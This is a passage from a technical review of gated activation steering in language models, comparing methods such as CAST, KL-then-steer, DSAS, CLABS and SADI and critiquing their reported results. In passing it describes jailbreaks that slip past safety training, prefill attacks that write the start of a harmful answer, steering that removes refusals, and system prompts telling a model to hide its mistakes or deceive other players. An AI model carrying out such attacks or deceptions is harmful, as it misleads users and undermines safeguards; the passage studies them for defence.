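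The test was fairly easy for the gate. The harmless prompts for both training and testing came from Alpaca, and few of its everyday tasks sound dangerous. The harmful training prompts were machine-written variations on Sorry-Bench questions, so they closely resembled the harmful test prompts. The gate could make more errors on requests that are harmful in an unfamiliar way, or on harmless requests about a dangerous subject.

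How Lee and colleagues counted refusals adds some uncertainty. They counted an answer as a refusal if a classifier flagged it or if it contained any of a list of expressions, including "sorry", "harmful" and "illegal". An answer that explained a crime and added that it was illegal would therefore count as a refusal.

The test also measured only refusals, not the quality of the answers. With the gate, Qwen 1.5 no longer refused to name two countries that use the euro, but the first one it named was the European Union. This mistake may well come from the small model itself, since the gate had left it unsteered.

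*PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of the collateral damage from changing activations, compares CAST with ungated steering. Both use the same refusal vector and strength, so any difference in the results comes from the gate.

### Choosing the direction of steering

A gate can also choose between two opposite ways of steering. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the content effect, a reasoning bias in which a model judges an argument by whether its content is believable instead of whether its logic holds. For instance, the premises "all apples are edible fruits" and "all apples are fruits" do not imply that all edible fruits are fruits. A biased model may accept the argument anyway because the conclusion is true.

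The researchers generated about 16,000 such arguments and varied validity and plausibility separately. They built a steering vector from the difference between activations that led to correct and incorrect judgements. When they tested eight models without worked examples in the prompt, a fixed strength improved the balance between accuracy and bias on six. On Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, no fixed strength did better than no steering. Negative values of α generally improved accuracy on valid arguments and positive values improved it on invalid ones, so any fixed value helped with one type of argument at the expense of the other.

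The remedy was to choose the sign of α separately for each argument. One version adapts CAST by building one condition vector for valid arguments and another for invalid ones, then choosing the sign according to which vector is more similar to the current activation. The other, K-CAST, stores the activations of all labelled training arguments instead of averaging them, and finds the k stored activations closest to the new one. It steers with −α if most of these come from valid arguments, and with +α otherwise.

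| Model | Method | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Unsteered | 77.8% | 17.5 |
| | Adapted CAST | 81.0% | 15.7 |
| | K-CAST | 92.6% | 4.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Unsteered | 85.3% | 7.1 |
| | Adapted CAST | 85.9% | 4.4 |
| | K-CAST | 85.3% | 5.2 |

The content effect is the average gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between plausible and implausible arguments and between valid and invalid ones. K-CAST, which keeps individual examples, nearly removed this effect on Llama and raised accuracy by almost 15 points. On Qwen, it reduced the effect without improving accuracy, and the simpler gate did slightly better.

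K-CAST's vote classifies the argument as valid or invalid, which is the same task the model has. The accuracy gain may therefore come largely from a good classifier pushing the model towards the classifier's answer. An operator should compare K-CAST with reporting the neighbours' vote directly, which needs no steering and cannot damage the model's text.

K-CAST also steers every input in one direction or the other, so a wrong vote pushes the model the wrong way. Valentino and colleagues checked side effects only for fixed steering, and on other models, so their results don't show how much damage K-CAST would do outside its own task. With fixed steering, perplexity on English, Chinese and German text rose by about 2% to 12%. On ProntoQA, a different test of deductive reasoning, accuracy rose by a few points on two models but fell from 62.2% to 52.2% on Gemma 2 9B.

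### Gated steering in SteeringSafety

Siu and colleagues tested gates more broadly in SteeringSafety, using the scores for effectiveness and entanglement described in the previous section. They compared three settings:

| Setting | Rejects vectors that disturb ordinary prompts too much | Checks the prompt before steering |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | No |
| Unfiltered | No | No |
| Gated | No | Yes |

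Comparing the gated and unfiltered settings best measures the gate's contribution, because the standard setting also restricts which vectors and strengths are available. Siu and colleagues made one change to the original CAST gate, reusing one of the candidate steering vectors to recognise the prompts instead of building a separate condition vector.

The results depended on the target:

- **Refusal:** The gated setting removed refusals as effectively as the unfiltered one, with entanglement close to that of the standard setting.
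- **Hallucination:** Gated steering was usually the most effective of the three settings and added only a little entanglement. On Gemma-2-2B, one gated method cut hallucinations by 54.5% on questions about contradictory passages.
- **Bias:** The gate did poorly because it opened too often. Siu and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the bias prompts and the ordinary Alpaca prompts used to calibrate the gate.

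Harmful requests are probably the easiest prompts for a gate to detect because they differ clearly from everyday instructions. Questions that test for bias can look like any other multiple-choice question, so a gate that detects them by their format will also turn on steering for unrelated tests.

Calibration scores did not predict these failures. The gates for implicit bias on Llama-3.1-8B had F1 scores of 0.96 to 0.97, while those for unsupported statements on Gemma-2-2B had scores of 0.70 to 0.78. A gate that never closes scores 0.67 when half the prompts belong to the target category. The scores measured how well each gate separated its target prompts from Alpaca prompts, but side effects depend on how the gate responds to every other kind of prompt.

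The worst gated result came from steering Llama-3.1-8B away from statements that contradict a supplied text. The model refused fewer harmful requests, showed far more bias in its explicit judgements and did worse on everyday moral questions. The models in this benchmark always chose the most probable next token, so a closed gate would have left their answers unchanged. The gate must therefore have opened on many prompts unrelated to hallucination, including some harmful requests.

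Gated bias steering had side effects. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it sharply reduced accuracy on questions about contradictory passages, and reducing implicit bias could worsen explicit bias. An operator therefore has to run all the side-effect tests with the gate in place, and should record how often the gate opens on each test.

### How often a gate steers harmless prompts

When a gate fails to turn on steering for a prompt that needs it, a likely reason is that the request is disguised. *AlphaSteer* (2025) includes a case study of a jailbreak, a harmful request reworded to get past a model's safety training. The jailbreak's activation lay on the border between the harmless and harmful clusters, and the unsteered model complied. A gate that reads the same activations could easily miss such a request.

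Even a low false-alarm rate matters, because most prompts are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1% are harmful, and its gate opens on 90% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but the 2% is close to the estimates for Hermes and Qwen.

| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Steered | 9,000 | 19,800 |
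| Not steered | 1,000 | 970,200 |

The gate steers 28,800 prompts, of which 19,800, or about 69%, are harmless. That is still far fewer than steering all 990,000 harmless prompts. But with a vector as strong as the one used on Hermes, the model would needlessly refuse about nine in ten of those 19,800.

The result depends heavily on how common harmful prompts are:

| Share of prompts that are harmful | Share of steered prompts that are harmless |
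|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 1% | 69% |
| 0.1% | 96% |

The first row corresponds to a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, where the gate has an excellent F1 score of 0.94. When only 1% of prompts are harmful, the same gate's F1 score falls to 0.46.

The choice of threshold should therefore depend on the mix of prompts. Suppose a stricter gate opens on 80% of harmful prompts and 0.2% of harmless ones. Its F1 score on an evenly split test is 0.89, so a grid search would choose the original gate instead. When only 1% of prompts are harmful, the stricter gate has an F1 score of 0.80 and steers 1,980 harmless prompts instead of 19,800, but it misses 2,000 harmful prompts instead of 1,000. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is, which F1 does not take into account. Fereidouni and colleagues' gate assumes that the wanted and unwanted concepts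 are equally likely, but they suggest assuming a lower probability for the unwanted one when most inputs are benign.

Real gates can be much less accurate. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) trained a probe to recognise suspicious prompts from the activations of Llama-2-7B-chat. The probe wrongly flagged 20% of the requests in MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational tasks, and caught 67% of the prompts in a benchmark of harmful requests and jailbreaks. If those rates held for the million prompts above, about 97% of the steered prompts would be harmless. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, flagged none of the MT-Bench requests and 70% of the attack benchmark, but it has about as many parameters as Llama-2-7B-chat. Some misses may not be errors, because the attack benchmark included ambiguous requests, such as fiction about a crime.

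Wherever the operator sets the threshold, a gate changes only how often side effects occur, not how large they are once it is open.

### Training the model to tolerate false alarms

Stickland and colleagues reduce the damage done when a gate triggers steering by mistake. Their method, KL-then-steer, first fine-tunes the model so that steering has less effect on ordinary prompts, then applies the steering vector. Unlike plain activation steering, it changes the model's weights, but one round of training can work for several steering vectors.

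During training, the model receives general questions while a random steering vector acts on its activations. These vectors represent the difference between concepts such as crime or anger and harmless ones such as tennis or science, and their strength and sign vary from batch to batch. Training minimises the average of

KL(steered model's next-token probabilities ‖ original model's next-token probabilities)

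The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. The fine-tuned model therefore learns to answer general questions as the original would, even when steered. Some batches have no steering, which helps preserve the model's normal behaviour.

Stickland and colleagues found that the model could still be steered on jailbreaks after this training, although in principle it could have learned to ignore steering altogether. Their explanation is that jailbreaks look very different from the general questions used in training, so the model learns to resist steering only on ordinary questions.

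They tested this with a vector against harmful answers, applied to every prompt without a gate. MT-Bench, scored out of 10, measured the quality of ordinary answers. For the attacks, the researchers wrote the beginning of a harmful answer into the model's reply and let the model continue:

| Model | Steering | Attack success rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 92% | 6.53 |
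| Original | Moderate | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | Strong | 74% | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer | None | 90% | 6.63 |
| KL-then-steer | Moderate | 88% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer | Strong | 74% | 5.17 |

Under strong steering, both models have an attack success rate of 74%, so their quality scores can be compared at equal effect. Relative to the original unsteered model, the score fell by 1.86 points without KL-then-steer training and by 1.36 with it, so the training prevented just over a quarter of the loss. Moderate steering lowered the KL-then-steer model's score by only 0.10 points, compared with 0.48 for the original model, but did little to stop these attacks. The attack test had only 50 requests, so small differences in success rate may be noise.

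The abstract reports a more impressive result, with the best method preventing 44% of jailbreaks with almost no loss of helpfulness. That method also includes fine-tuning on examples of good and bad answers to harmful requests. In the paper's table of results, the combination lowers the success rate of hand-written jailbreaks from 20.3% to 13.5%, a reduction of about a third. The additional fine-tuning alone lowers it to 14.3%, so KL-then-steer and the vector account for little of the improvement.

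The training carried over to another behaviour. With a vector against sycophancy, the fine-tuned model chose the user's suggested answer less often than the original model did at the same steering strength, and answered more questions correctly.

A gate can reduce the damage by a similar amount without retraining. Steering the original model only when Llama Guard 2 flagged the prompt worked about as well as KL-then-steer without a gate. Operators may therefore gain little from KL-then-steer training if their classifier is reliable, but they have more reason to use it if they rely on an error-prone probe.

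KL-then-steer may preserve the model's answers to some wrongly flagged prompts better than others. A gate is most likely to make mistakes on harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as a novelist's question about poison. These prompts are also less like the general questions used in training, so steering may still affect the answers strongly. MT-Bench consists mainly of ordinary tasks such as writing, mathematics and coding, so an operator would need to test the steered model separately on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

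## Deciding token by token while the model writes

A prompt gate turns steering on or off for the whole answer, but the need for steering can change from one sentence to the next. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a heated town meeting. The request isn't toxic, so a prompt gate such as CAST leaves steering off, and the model writes eleven polite sentences before it repeats an insult in the twelfth. If the gate had turned steering on, it would have steered the polite sentences too. In the two-axis example, steering lowers safety by 2 units per token. Steering a whole answer of 300 tokens therefore lowers it by 600 units in total, while steering only the 20 tokens around the insult lowers it by 40.

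A token gate decides at every position whether to steer, using the activation the model has just computed there. Each mistake affects one token instead of a whole answer, but the gate has many more chances to make one. If a gate opens wrongly on 1% of tokens, independently of each other, it will open wrongly at least once in about 99% of 500-token answers.

### Scaling the strength with a probe

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a probe to an existing steering method at each layer. Their method, DSAS, therefore suits an operator who already has a working vector. For an activation h, the probe gives a number g(h) between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the token is to belong to unwanted text. DSAS mixes the original and the steered activation in that proportion:

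h' = (1 − g(h)) h + g(h) T(h)

Here T(h) is the activation after full steering. If steering adds αv, the formula reduces to the general gate formula, h' = h + α g(h) v. With v = (3, −1) and α = 2, the activation of a token with g(h) = 0.9 shifts by (5.4, −1.8), and that of a token with g(h) = 0.05 shifts by (0.3, −0.1). Fereidouni and colleagues' method, GAPS, adds a second gate.

The toxicity training data consists of 96 sentences: 32 toxic, 32 non-toxic that represent the desired behaviour, and 32 more non-toxic as controls. The steering method learns from the first two groups, and the probe learns to separate the toxic sentences from the controls. The labels apply to whole sentences, and a toxic sentence contains many harmless words. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues therefore average the activations over each sentence before fitting the probe, then apply it to single tokens at run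 time.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) offers another way to train such a probe. A written instruction affects the activations strongly at some tokens and weakly at others, and the paper fits a small probe to predict that strength. This provides a training signal for every token without hand labelling. The paper warns that imitating the instruction's effect at every layer may add noise that spreads through the rest of the model.

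The DSAS tests used prompts designed to draw out toxic text. For each method, the table gives the lowest toxicity reached while perplexity on Wikipedia rose by at most 5% and MMLU accuracy fell by at most 3%, relative to the unsteered model. LinEAS is a steering method that learns to rescale and shift activations at all layers together.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
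| Unsteered | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Difference of means | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Difference of means with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| LinEAS | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |

Under these limits, DSAS lowered toxicity further for every steering method and model tested. But on Qwen 2.5 7B, CAST did better than two of the three DSAS combinations, so an operator with a good prompt gate cannot assume that a token gate will do better.

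Both side-effect measures use neutral text, so they mostly test how well the gate stays shut and provide little information about the quality of the text once it opens. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also steered a model away from bananas, as a harmless stand-in for toxicity. When the prompt was the opening of a fairy tale, two of the three plain steering methods made the model write about programming, and the third made it write about an ancient Chinese text. With DSAS, the model continued the tale even at twice the strength. When the prompt was about a monkey eating bananas, DSAS removed the bananas, but one version described the monkey living in a numbered text file.

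### A separate gate for each behaviour

One gate is not enough when an operator wants to steer several behaviours, because a token may need a push towards one and not another. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, give each behaviour its own vector and gate. Their method, MAT-Steer, adds up the gated vectors:

h' = h + g₁(h)v₁ + g₂(h)v₂ + …

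It then rescales the result to the original length of h. Training finds the vectors and gates together, so MAT-Steer replaces an existing vector instead of adding a gate to it. The training objective has four parts:

- Steered activations from undesirable answers should match those from desirable answers, in their spread as well as their average.
- The gates should stay near zero on desirable answers.
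- Even on undesirable answers, most gates should be zero.
- The vectors should be perpendicular to each other, to limit interference between behaviours.

The researchers trained one set of MAT-Steer vectors on Llama-3.1-8B for truthfulness, toxicity and bias. In multiple-choice tests, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 61.9% on TruthfulQA, from 48.1% to 57.6% on Toxigen and from 51.8% to 60.3% on BBQ. LITO, an earlier steering method, reached 58.6%, 54.1% and 58.1%. For open-ended answers, the researchers took 500 good and 500 bad examples for each of five qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence, and trained on 40% of them. GPT-4 scored MAT-Steer's answers above LITO's in 56% of comparisons.

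These results don't establish how much choosing which tokens to steer contributes. Nguyen and colleagues compare MAT-Steer with steering every token, random tokens or only the last one, but the table appears to mix two models. The caption names Llama-3.1-8B, and the MAT-Steer row repeats the paper's figures for that model, but the unsteered row repeats those for Qwen2.5-7B. The evidence on side effects is also weak. The fluency test checks whether answers resemble correct reference answers more than incorrect ones, which measures truthfulness more than fluency.

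At run time, MAT-Steer steers only the tokens of the user's question. If the question is how immigration has harmed the job market, it can steer strongly at "harmed" and hardly at all at "how". This is more precise than making one decision for the whole prompt, but the method cannot respond to anything the model writes later.

### Spending a fixed budget of steered tokens

A token gate can seem to cause few side effects simply because it steers few tokens. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) removes this advantage by giving every gate the same budget, the share of tokens it may steer. All gates also use the same steering vector, strength and layer, so they differ only in which tokens they steer.

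The simpler gate, CFP, measures how far each activation extends along the desired direction and steers the token if that value is below a threshold. A search on separate texts finds the threshold that opens the gate on the required share of tokens. Steering must be on during the search because it changes the activations that the gate measures next.

CFP looks at each token in isolation, so it cannot distinguish a brief dip from a passage that has drifted off target. CLABS adds a running average of recent misalignment. It first expresses the alignment of the current token as ŝ, the number of standard deviations above or below the average, and then computes

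e = s* − ŝ

ē = (1 − β) × (previous ē) + βe

p = p₀ + κₚe + κᵢē, limited to the range from 0 to 1

The target level is s*, and e is how far the token falls short of it. The running average ē starts at zero, and β sets how quickly old errors lose weight in it. CLABS steers the token with probability p. The weights on the current error and the running average are κₚ and κᵢ, and p₀ is the offset that calibration adjusts to meet the budget.

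The following example uses the paper's settings of s* = 0.75, β = 0.2, κₚ = 1 and κᵢ = 0.2. The offset p₀ = −0.2 and the alignments are invented.

| Token | ŝ | e | ē | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | −0.2 + 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.32 |
| 2 | −0.75 | 1.5 | 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.38 | −0.2 + 1.5 + 0.076 = 1.376, cut to 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.38 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.404 | −0.2 + 0.5 + 0.081 = 0.38 |

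Tokens 1 and 3 are equally aligned, so CFP would treat them alike. CLABS is more likely to steer token 3 because the text just before it was further off target. The difference is only 6 percentage points, since these settings give the current token five times the weight of the running average.

### What the stability theorem assumes

CLABS reads activations that its own earlier steering has affected, and feedback loops of this kind can overshoot. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that the loop is stable if the alignment of the next token follows a simple linear rule:

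next ŝ = φŝ + (1 − φ)b + rm + noise

Here φ is the share of the current alignment that carries over, b is the level without steering, and r is the push from steering one token. The value of m is 1 if CLABS steers the current token and 0 otherwise. The theorem assumes that φ, b and r stay constant, that the noise averages zero and has limited variance, and that p never reaches 0 or 1.

Under these assumptions, CLABS is stable if κₚr is no larger than φ and κᵢr stays below a limit that depends on β. The expected error then settles at a fixed level, and its variance stays bounded. For a fixed p₀, a larger κᵢ brings the expected error closer to zero but cannot eliminate it. With the paper's settings, the second condition always holds when the first does, so CLABS is stable if r is no larger than φ. To check this, an operator would have to estimate r and φ from steered text.

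The assumption about p is hard to satisfy with these settings. Because κₚ = 1, p stays between 0 and 1 only while ŝ is within a band about one standard deviation wide. If alignment followed a normal distribution with the same spread as the calibration text, at most about 38% of tokens would fall in that band. Token 2 in the example falls outside it. Eshraghi and colleagues present the theorem as a guarantee only for the linear model and use experiments to show how CLABS performs on real text.

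### Effect and fluency at the same budget

The experiments steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B away from toxicity or towards fear or sadness. On the test prompts, the share of tokens each gate steered was within 4 percentage points of its budget. CFP and CLABS had the largest effect of any gates for every combination of model and behaviour. At the smallest budgets, their effect was two to three times that of steering random tokens, or of steering where the model was uncertain about the next word.

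The gap narrowed as the budget grew. On the two emotions, CLABS kept 89% to 92% of the full effect while steering about half of the tokens. *A Coin Flip Per Token*, an earlier paper with the same first author, reported that steering a random half of the tokens kept over 95% of the toxicity reduction on Llama, so a better choice of tokens can add little in such a case.

On Gemma, the choice still mattered at half the tokens. Eshraghi and colleagues tested the parts of CLABS separately on toxic prompts, with answers of up to 64 tokens:

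| What sets the steering probability | Reduction in toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (constant probability) | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Running average only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Current token only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| Both (CLABS) | 0.24 | 8.6 |

Without steering, perplexity was 8.4. CLABS had twice the effect of random steering and did less damage, so it is better at both equal budget and equal effect. Most of the gain comes from reading the current token. The running average adds 0.03, not much more than the variation of 0.02 between runs.

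A second test measured fluency on 200 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, with Gemma steered away from toxicity. Perplexity was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 when every token was steered.

| Gate | 20% budget | 50% budget | 80% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.6 | 30.2 | 39.9 |
| Tokens where the model is uncertain | 24.8 | 28.1 | 36.2 |
| CFP | 23.1 | 24.5 | 27.8 |
| CLABS | 22.8 | 23.9 | 26.5 |

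Part of this advantage may come from steering fewer tokens. The paper reports how often the gates opened on the toxicity and emotion prompts, but not on the AlpacaEval instructions. If the threshold was set using toxic prompts, CFP's gate may open less often on ordinary text, which is already non-toxic, while random steering steers the same share of tokens on any text. The smaller test on toxic prompts is therefore better evidence that choosing the right tokens preserves fluency.

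Choosing the right tokens to steer also cannot make a disruptive goal harmless. When Gemma was steered towards fear at half of the tokens, two judge models preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one in about 47% of cases with CFP and 45% to 46% with CLABS. Prompting for fear instead scored 48% to 50%, but its effect was weaker than either gate's at all but the smallest budgets.

### Selective steering in long conversations

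*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares uniform steering with two token gates, StTP and StMP, in conversation tests. Both gates use a boundary fitted to separate, for example, honest answers from dishonest ones, and leave a token unchanged if its activation lies on the honest side. If the activation lies on the dishonest side, StTP moves it to a fixed point well inside the honest range, while StMP moves it in proportion to its distance from the boundary. With α = 1, StMP mirrors the activation across the boundary, so an activation 3 units into the dishonest side ends up 3 units into the honest side, and one 0.1 units into the dishonest side moves by 0.2 units.

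A system prompt told Llama-3.3-70B either to conceal its own mistakes or to be dismissive towards a distressed user. The tests covered 20 five-turn conversations about mistakes and 40 ten-turn conversations with distressed users. The steering settings were based on single answers. Uniform steering, StTP and StMP all kept the model honest or compassionate throughout. But in the ten-turn conversations, uniform steering made the text less coherent, and the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18%. Repetition increased less with StTP and stayed stable with StMP.

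These results depend on steering the prompt as well as the answer. Honesty scores after a single question were 24 out of 100 without steering, 38 to 42 when the researchers steered only the tokens that the model wrote, and 62 to 77 when they steered all tokens. They think this is because steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts writing. A gate that acts only during writing may therefore start too late, even if it recognises every bad token.

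### Steered states in the attention cache

Steering a token also affects later tokens through the key-value (KV) cache. To write each new token, a model needs information about all the earlier ones. To avoid recomputing it, each layer stores two vectors in the cache for every past token: a key, which determines how strongly later tokens draw on that token, and a value, which is the information they receive.

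When an operator steers a token at one layer, the layers above compute and cache that token's keys and values from the altered activation. Every later token draws on these keys and values, including tokens in later turns if the software keeps the cache. If the operator steers the later tokens too, they carry both their own shift and traces of the earlier ones.

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this KV-cache contamination in *Prompt-Activation Duality* and identify it as a major reason steering fails in long conversations. According to their project page, *Improving Activation Steering*, coherence fell from turn to turn under standard steering, even when single answers looked good. A system prompt asking for the same behaviour remained stable in the same test, so conversation length alone does not explain the decline.

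GCAD measures what a system prompt contributes to the output of the attention heads. It then adds a similar contribution at the same place, with a gate for each token, instead of adding a larger vector to the residual stream. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with vectors for personality traits, this reduced the average loss of coherence over a conversation from 18.6 points to 1.9 and raised expression of the trait at the tenth turn from 78.0% to 93.1%. Because GCAD also changes the source of the steering signal and where it acts, these figures don't show how much the gate contributes.

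*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) also finds a decline when steered states stay in the cache. Over 20 turns on Qwen3-8B with difference-of-means steering, the share of replies that were fluent and expressed the intended concept fell from 36% to 10% because the model began repeating itself. The share also fell from 91% to 71% when a system prompt was used instead, so some of the decline in long conversations occurs without steering.

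A steered state in the cache can also be useful. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions, steering one existing token changes an attention head's output exactly as adding a token to the prompt would. Across four models and five tasks, steering briefly, sometimes at a single token, often preserved more of the model's general ability than steering throughout, with a comparable steering effect. Contamination may therefore depend on how many states steering alters and how strongly. Steering only a few tokens at the start requires no probe, so it is worth trying before building a token gate.

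### Where token gates fail

The clearest failure in these tests comes from applying a gate to text unlike its training data. The honesty boundary for StTP and StMP came from honest and dishonest answers about mistakes. On Llama-3.3-70B, many neutral tokens fell on the dishonest side, so the gates steered the model on ordinary exam questions. The trait scores below come from single answers under the malicious system prompts. The unsteered model scored 82.2% on MMLU.

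| Method | Honesty score | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion score | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| StTP | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| StMP | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

StTP made the model about as honest as uniform steering did but lost more MMLU accuracy, so its gate did not protect general knowledge. StMP lost only about 3 points, partly because it barely moves tokens near the boundary, but it restored less honesty. For compassion, where the boundary worked better, both gates did less damage than uniform steering.

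The lost accuracy also makes another of the paper's results harder to interpret. In a game where some players win by deceiving the others, steering the deceivers towards honesty raised the other side's win rate from 49% to 95% with StTP and to 80% with StMP. The paper attributes this to honesty, on the grounds that the gates cause no measurable loss of capability. The MMLU results contradict that claim for StTP, so the StMP result is more convincing, since some of the deceivers steered with StTP may have played worse.

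Researchers have only partly tested whether a gate still works on activations that steering has already changed. DSAS fits its probes to unsteered text, but at run time each layer receives activations altered by steering at earlier layers. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues expect this to be harmless, since an activation that has already moved away from toxicity gets a lower score and therefore less steering. They also trained a version with probes fitted to steered activations, and it performed about as well as the original on most models. This suggests that the mismatch matters little for toxicity, but the test does not cover long conversations. A gate could also open and close repeatedly as the behaviour fades and returns. The CLABS theorem gives conditions that prevent this in the linear model, but nobody has shown that they hold for real text.

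Opening too late is another likely problem for gates, although these experiments do not isolate it. A gate can react only to information already in the activation, so if nothing foreshadows an insult, the gate opens after the model has written it. The running average ē in CLABS could delay the response further. After a long passage in which e = −1, ē is also about −1. If the next token has e = 1, ē rises only to −0.6, and with p₀ = −0.2 the steering probability is 0.68 instead of the 0.8 that the current token alone would give. Some methods regenerate the offending words, which takes extra computation. To test for this problem, an operator could place the trigger at different points in long answers and count how many unwanted tokens appear before the gate opens.

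The gates add almost no computing time. On Llama-3.3-70B, generating a token took 60.9 milliseconds without steering and between 60.6 and 61.3 with the three methods in the conversation tests, a difference within measurement noise. Eshraghi and colleagues estimate that their gates increase the model's computation by about a millionth. Setting up a gate takes more effort, because each new model needs its own probe, threshold and choice of layer. The timing test ran one conversation at a time, so it is still unknown how much time the gates add when many run at once.

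## Adjusting strength and direction to the meaning of the input

Even a gate that opens on exactly the right inputs adds the same vector to all of them. If inputs with different meanings lie in different regions of activation space, a shift that brings one activation to the target behaviour may move another too far or in the wrong direction. SADI, IDEEA, In-Distribution Steering and CLAS therefore use the current activation to set the strength or direction of steering.

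There is some evidence for this premise. *IDEEA* plots activations from one attention head of Llama 2 7B, where those from truthful answers form several clusters. Adding the difference of means moves the untruthful ones into only part of the area these clusters cover. Braun found that steering vectors are unreliable mainly because the example pairs used to build them point in different directions, while the strength they need is fairly predictable. If so, choosing a direction for each input should help more than adjusting the strength, although CLAS makes large gains with fixed directions.

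### Scaling the input's own activations

Wang, Yang and Peng (2025), in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, introduce SADI. It starts with a difference of means between questions followed by a correct answer and the same questions followed by a wrong one, measured at the last token. But it uses the result only to find the K elements that differ most. A mask M has a 1 at those elements and a 0 everywhere else. For a new input with activation A, SADI computes

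A' = A + δ(A ⊙ M)

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists element by element and δ sets the strength. Here is an invented example with four elements, K = 2 and δ = 2:

| | Element 1 | Element 2 | Element 3 | Element 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Mask | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| First input after SADI | 2 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Second input | 2 | −3 | 4 | 0 |
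| Second input after SADI | 2 | −9 | 4 | 0 |

Correct answers have higher values at element 2 on average. SADI raises that value for the first input but lowers it for the second, because the formula takes its signs from the input and ignores the sign of the average difference. SADI therefore assumes that an input already has the right sign at the selected elements and needs only a larger magnitude. Fixed steering with the same mask would add (0, 1.8, 0, 1.2) to both inputs.

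Wang and colleagues compared SADI with contrastive activation addition (CAA) and with Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which adds fixed vectors at selected attention heads. On seven multiple-choice tasks with Llama 2 7B Chat, average accuracy was 64.9% without steering, 67.7% with ITI, 68.4% with CAA and 70.1% when SADI scaled the outputs of attention heads. Wang and colleagues say that all three versions of SADI outperform the baselines, but the versions that scale neurons and hidden states averaged 67.2% and 66.1%, both below ITI and CAA. The hidden-state version was also erratic, lowering accuracy on story completion from 65.1% to 56.0% and, on Mistral 7B, accuracy on yes/no question answering from 71.8% to 49.4%.

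The input-dependent part seems to help. Replacing it with the fixed shift lowered the head version's accuracy on all five tasks tested, by 7.6 points on COPA (a test of cause and effect) and 10.3 on story completion, but by less than a point on two others. However, scaling randomly chosen heads also beat no steering on all five tasks and produced almost half of SADI's gain on story completion. Some of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on finding the elements that carry the behaviour.

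Wang and colleagues did not measure side effects. MMLU accuracy rose from 44.9% to 48.2%, but they steered for MMLU directly, with its own mask and settings. They expect SADI to preserve other behaviours because it does not change the unmasked elements. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Their search over settings gives reason for caution, because some combinations of strength and number of heads reduced accuracy to 0% on three of the four tasks shown.

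### Choosing among several directions

*IDEEA* still adds a vector, but it prepares several for each attention head it steers. It selects the heads where a probe best separates good examples from bad. It sorts the good and bad activations separately into the same number of clusters, between two and six, and pairs each bad cluster with one good cluster. Each pair gives a direction from the centre of the bad cluster to the centre of the good one. Of all the ways to pair the clusters, the method keeps the one whose directions have the highest average cosine similarity.

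Suppose the bad clusters have centres at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the good ones at (0, 3) and (6, 3). Pairing them in order gives the directions (0, 3) and (2, 3), with a similarity of 0.83. The crossed pairing gives (6, 3) and (−4, 3), with a similarity of −0.45, so the method keeps the first pairing. A new activation near (0, 0) then moves straight up, and one near (4, 0) moves up and to the right. If the clusters are equally large, the difference of means is (1, 3), which matches neither direction exactly.

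The nearest-cluster version picks the direction of the closest centre. The min-perp version picks the direction with the smallest component perpendicular to the activation, so that steering turns the activation as little as possible. Scores fell on all six models when the method paired the nearest good centre with the nearest bad one separately for each input.

The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, on six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The score combines how often answers are true and how often they are informative. Averaged over the models, min-perp raised it by 34.2% relative to no steering, compared with 16.2% for ITI, 10.8% for CAA and 17.4% for SEA, which projects activations onto selected directions instead of adding a vector. But Gemma-2 2B scored only 0.279 without steering, so its rise to 0.572 with min-perp is a gain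 of 105%. Without that model, the average gains are about 20% for min-perp and 21% for SEA, so min-perp's advantage over SEA comes from that model alone. Its advantage over ITI and CAA remains.

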